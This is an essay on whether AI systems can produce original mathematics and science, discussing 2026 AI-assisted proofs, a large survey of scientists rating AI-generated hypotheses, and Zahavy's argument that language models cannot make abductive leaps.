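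The November proof of the full hypothesis is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a parallel problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Roughly, Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is at 3, the equation has at most 100. Mathematicians find how many times a zero is repeated, called its "multiplicity", by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number such as 7.

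In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge explains that the proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which does a similar job. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which is a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion alone was enough to astonish other mathematicians.

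Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the setting where they might apply. He writes that Claude then far outpaced him. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI released a result, to November 16, so the proof also built on mathematics produced by another company's AI.

The proof is correct. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, in 175,187 files. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate checks, including one with an independently written checking program, and all finished without errors. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages on November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Until people have worked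 through the proof, nobody can say with much confidence how much of it is new.

In an earlier attempt in August, Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the 1/2 line to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of Claude check its approaches. Abandoning failed ideas and checking the rest is deep processing. The number theorist James Maynard said that none of these approaches could lead to the full hypothesis, and the November proof took a different route.

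### A new code and a borrowed formula

The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which each item needs one of k colors, and each rule determines one item's color from another's, such as "if A is red, B is green". If all the rules can hold together, the puzzle is easy, because a player can try each color for one item and follow the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard when even a few rules conflict. He proposed that, with enough colors, no fast method can tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can, unless P = NP. If Khot is right, the best-known approximate methods for many other problems are as good as fast methods can get.

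Proofs of this kind usually encode each color as a long string of bits, so that a checker who reads only two or three bits is likely to notice an inconsistent answer. In the standard "long code" for ten colors, the string has one entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to mark every color yes or no. The string for red lists red's mark in each. A "noise test" compares two entries whose markings differ slightly, since the two entries should usually agree.

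In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked toward a proof for as long as he has known her. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, rather than using the long code or a known shorter one. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how that work could get around known impossibility results. She still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist.

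This is the best evidence in the October release that a model invented a method, but it is one expert's impression after a day of reading, at a time when Aaronson thought almost no human had understood any of the proofs. People were also getting close. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumors of an AI proof.

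Matrix multiplication is another candidate. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had slowly lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The October release lowered it to 9/4, using what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 tables would take 10¹² steps by the school method and 10⁹ by the new one. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

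Other successes came from applying a known tool to a new problem. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model disproved this with a construction based on a high-dimensional shape, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People substantially improved its result within weeks.

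Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto explained in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems try all the known methods and can also keep working longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed. A person would probably have given up on such a tedious route without some hint of success. Several experts OpenAI consulted noted that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample.

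Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how an amateur named Price gave a language model another of Erdős's problems, one that people had approached formulaically. Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics. Specialists tend to repeat the opening moves they learned in their field, while a language model has also read the neighboring fields and may try their tools in a long attempt.

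Some AI-assisted records still depend on old methods. An elliptic curve is a certain kind of equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, and its "rank" measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. The rank of this curve is 1 because all its fractional solutions can be built from x = 3, y = 5. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The models extended an existing search, which is useful but would count as exploration in Boden's scheme.

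### What is public about the training

OpenAI has published little that helps explain where these abilities come from. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the October results, attributes them to an "internal frontier model" and says that an average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. The company also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on the number of problems attempted. The announcement does not describe the training data or methods. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

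Leading developers generally add reinforcement learning to pretraining, and the model clearly reasoned at length before answering. Nobody has published the same tests on the base model, so the results cannot show what pretraining on human text would achieve by itself. They are still strong evidence against the stronger claim that a system built on human text must stay within what people already know.

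It is also unclear exactly which human text the models learned from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a similar approach, Buckmaster asked whether its model had trained on those sessions. He says he never got an answer, in a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not accessed the pair's private data, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that the drafts were in the training data.

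OpenAI also had a hint of another kind. It began its search on September 1 after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. Its agents finished the proof about 88 hours after they started. Knowing that a problem can be solved is worth something to any mathematician, since it makes a long search look less like a waste of time. Specialists also dispute whether the result answers the question as intended. It seems eligible for the prize only because of a controversial loophole, as Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

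### Hypotheses for experimental science

Most sciences have no proof checker, so researchers have to ask experts or run experiments to judge new ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026), from James Evans's group at the University of Chicago, is the largest such survey of experts. The group collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had a model pick out each paper's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. They discarded a paper's puzzle and background if any sentence in them came too close to its hypotheses. They then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the remaining puzzles and backgrounds alone.

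Each author received five of the resulting hypotheses about their own paper and rated how novel, feasible and probable each one was, and how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers.

Models without a reasoning stage proposed similar hypotheses, as Jiang and colleagues' results on chatbots would suggest. Reasoning models proposed more varied ones, and the researchers found no significant difference in diversity between these and hypotheses written by humans. The gain was more closely associated with having a reasoning stage than with model size. This suggests that the narrowing seen in chatbots' quick answers does not extend to everything a model can produce. However, the researchers measured diversity as the distance between texts' meanings, which does not show whether the hypotheses are good.

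The models were much worse at proposing null hypotheses, which here means predictions that an expected effect is absent, such as "this drug has no effect on that tumor". Scientists proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists proposed one, no model did. The rarity of null hypotheses in papers does not fully explain this, because a model that merely matched its training text would propose them about as often as scientists do.

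The researchers suggest that publishing habits are partly responsible, since scientists tend to publish positive results and leave failed studies unpublished. Post-training on human preferences could also make models too agreeable, but base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than post-trained ones. The models also rarely stated a null hypothesis when they could search the web. The study is some of the most direct evidence that ideas that are rare in the written record are even rarer in what models suggest.

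The scientists themselves had conservative tastes. How probable a hypothesis seemed to them affected their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as how novel it seemed. They preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. Training a model on these preferences would push it toward safe ideas, much as raters' preferences favor pleasant poems.

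No language model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. On a scale of 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI's hypotheses an average novelty of 6.67 and the authors' own 4.36, but the researchers found no support for this difference in the scientists' ratings. Counts of unseen word strings, a standard measure of originality in prose, were close to useless for predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel.

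A good hypothesis also needs a test that could prove it wrong. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four leading models propose research ideas from 200 groups of related papers, then compared the proposals in pairs. This produced a clear ranking of the models, which depended more on the quality of the tests and measurements they proposed than on fluent writing. The study compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show how they compare with scientists.

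Ratings are still opinions about what an experiment would find, but some hypotheses from Google's AI Co-Scientist, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2026, have held up in the laboratory. A scientist sets a goal, and several copies of the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize and rank them, and revise the best. When asked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, the system suggested some that stopped leukemia cells growing in a dish at doses that patients could plausibly take. Many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients. The system was also again combining existing knowledge, by pairing known drugs with a known disease, and people set the goal and did the experiments.

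### Zahavy's argument that models can't "jump"

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published the most developed argument that successes like these miss something essential. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. They can be illustrated with a wet street:

- Deduction applies a rule. Rain makes streets wet, and it rained, so the street is wet.
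- Induction finds a rule. It rained on twenty nights and the street was wet each time, so rain makes streets wet.
- Abduction invents an explanation. The street is wet although nobody saw rain, so perhaps a pipe burst.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction, which he identifies with compressing data, and are rapidly mastering deduction. But he says Einstein could not have reached general relativity, his theory of gravity, through either. Einstein needed an abductive jump to new axioms, which he made by imagining physical experiences such as falling. Zahavy concludes that language models cannot make such a jump because they have no such experiences.

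**Induction.** Zahavy's case that Einstein was not compressing data rests on how good Newton's theory was. Experiments had shown to within one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifted by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Mercury goes around the Sun about 415 times in a century, and each orbit covers 1,296,000 seconds of arc, so the error was

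43 / (415 × 1,296,000) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸,

or less than one part in ten million. A system that only wanted better predictions would have had almost nothing to gain from a new theory. Zahavy thinks it would have added an unseen planet, as astronomers did when they proposed "Vulcan".

This argument is strong for a program that learns from measurements of planets, but weaker for a language model, which learns from what physicists write, including their complaints. Einstein was bothered by a contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the new theory of electromagnetism, which works through fields. Zahavy grants that an AI could plausibly find this contradiction in the literature, and he counts copying the electromagnetic equations to make a field theory of gravity as deduction. The remaining jump is the choice of axioms, especially Einstein's idea that acceleration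 mimics gravity.

Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that it might have avoided Einstein's mistakes. In 1913, Einstein and Marcel Grossmann wrongly rejected equations that were nearly right, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy sees this kind of deduction as a search that computers do well.

In a reply recounted in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026), a writer named Zheng-Xin goes further and questions whether Einstein's jump was necessary at all. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived the same equations from special relativity and quantum theory by treating gravity as the exchange of a certain kind of particle. That route is largely deductive, but Feynman had quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915, and he knew what answer he was looking for. The example shows that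 a theory can be reached in several ways, though probably not that Einstein could have taken this one.

**Abduction and the body.** The claim that a jump requires physical experience has attracted the most replies. Balani and Panda's counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of light the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is another constant. There is no limit to how high the frequencies go, so the total energy would be infinite. With packets, the average becomes

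hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

When hν is ten times kT, an oscillator's average energy is about 0.00045 kT, or roughly 1/2,200 of the classical value. High frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total energy is no longer infinite. Planck did not need to imagine falling or touching anything to derive this result.

Balani and Panda also describe a reply from another critic, Farmer, who thinks that most scientific abduction may need a body, except for recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same. Einstein's realization about gravity and inertia might be an example. If so, the elevator in his thought experiment helped him notice that they are the same, and another representation might have helped him notice it too.

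Balani and Panda still conclude that language models can't jump. In their view, Planck changed the rules because the penalty for keeping the old ones had grown too high, and a system needs some physical mechanism that penalizes its errors in this way. They argue that a language model with fixed parameters has no such mechanism. They cite experiments in which the spread of a model's output probabilities hardly changed as causal problems got harder, even though its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%.

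That result suggests the model did not detect how badly it was doing, but it doesn't show that a lack of physical consequences was the reason. Reinforcement learning also gives errors consequences, because it changes the parameters that produced them, and models can now test and drop hundreds of ideas within a single task. Balani and Panda also claim that Planck had no dataset to compress, but he first found his radiation formula by fitting new measurements in October 1900. He introduced the packets two months later to explain why the formula worked.

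**Giving up the usual answer.** Zahavy's worry about Vulcan is that a model will patch a familiar theory when it should replace it. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested a small version of this. In their simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between one known input and one known output. With no other information, the natural answer is that the hidden set has a single member. The puzzle then adds an operation on the hidden set with these requirements:

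- It leaves the member linked to the input where it is.
- It moves at least one member.
- Doing it twice puts everything back.
- The set has no more than three members.

Only one structure fits: a set of three, in which one member stays put and the other two swap places.

The researchers gave fourteen models 259 such puzzles, many of them much larger, with and without the constraints. On the main set, three models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 tries without the constraints and the correct unusual answer in 159 of 162 tries with them. Across all runs, the fourteen models gave the ruled-out answer once in 13,300 tries, although their other answers could still be wrong. GPT-4, by contrast, often fell back on a familiar sentence when McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode an unlikely one.

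Shi and colleagues are careful about how much this proves. They supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy. They have defined later steps, such as checking whether a new structure agrees with evidence found afterwards, but have not yet tested models on them. Their result removes one reason to think models can't jump, which is that they are stuck with their defaults.

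### Do the autumn's proofs refute Zahavy?

Strictly speaking, these proofs don't contradict Zahavy's conclusion, which was about choosing new axioms. A proof starts from axioms that mathematicians already accept, and Zahavy granted in January that models could plausibly do this kind of work. The scale of the results might still have surprised him, because he had in mind systems that earned medals in school competitions.

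In practice, though, his line between deduction and abduction is harder to draw. Checking the Unique Games proof is deduction, but the axioms don't determine which code to invent. Someone or something had to guess that a strange recursive construction would have the right properties, then check. Claude's suggestion of a chain of √X lifts was a similar guess. Peirce's abduction means proposing something that would explain a fact if it were true, and much of proof-finding looks like that. The models made these good guesses without having bodies.

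The remaining difference is how guesses are checked. Lean can reject a bad mathematical guess within minutes, so a model can try hundreds of them. A new axiom of physics has to wait for evidence. Astronomers did not confirm Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight until 1919, four years after he published his equations. Zahavy may be right that models would do badly at guessing such axioms, but the reason might be that checking them is slow and expensive. His paper gives no experiment that would distinguish this explanation from the models' lack of a body.

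### Posing the question

Wolf complained in 2025 that models answer questions but don't ask them. There is little evidence on this point. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reports cases in which a system formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. The article rates the best AI-assisted results of the time as equal to those in professional journals, but does not assess the quality of the questions separately.

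Language models' famous results answered questions that people had posed. Riemann, Erdős and Khot posed theirs decades or more before a model answered them, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems for its October release. In Evans's survey, the puzzles came from the scientists' papers. Some new questions must have come up along the way, since nobody had asked about Claude's chain of √X lifts before it existed, but they served a goal that a person had set.

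It is also hard to tell whether a question is good. The scientists in Evans's survey favored ideas close to their own, so they might well underrate a valuable but unusual one. Even the person who asks a question may not know its value. In 1859, Riemann wrote that he had stopped trying to prove his hypothesis after some brief attempts, because he did not need it for what he was doing.
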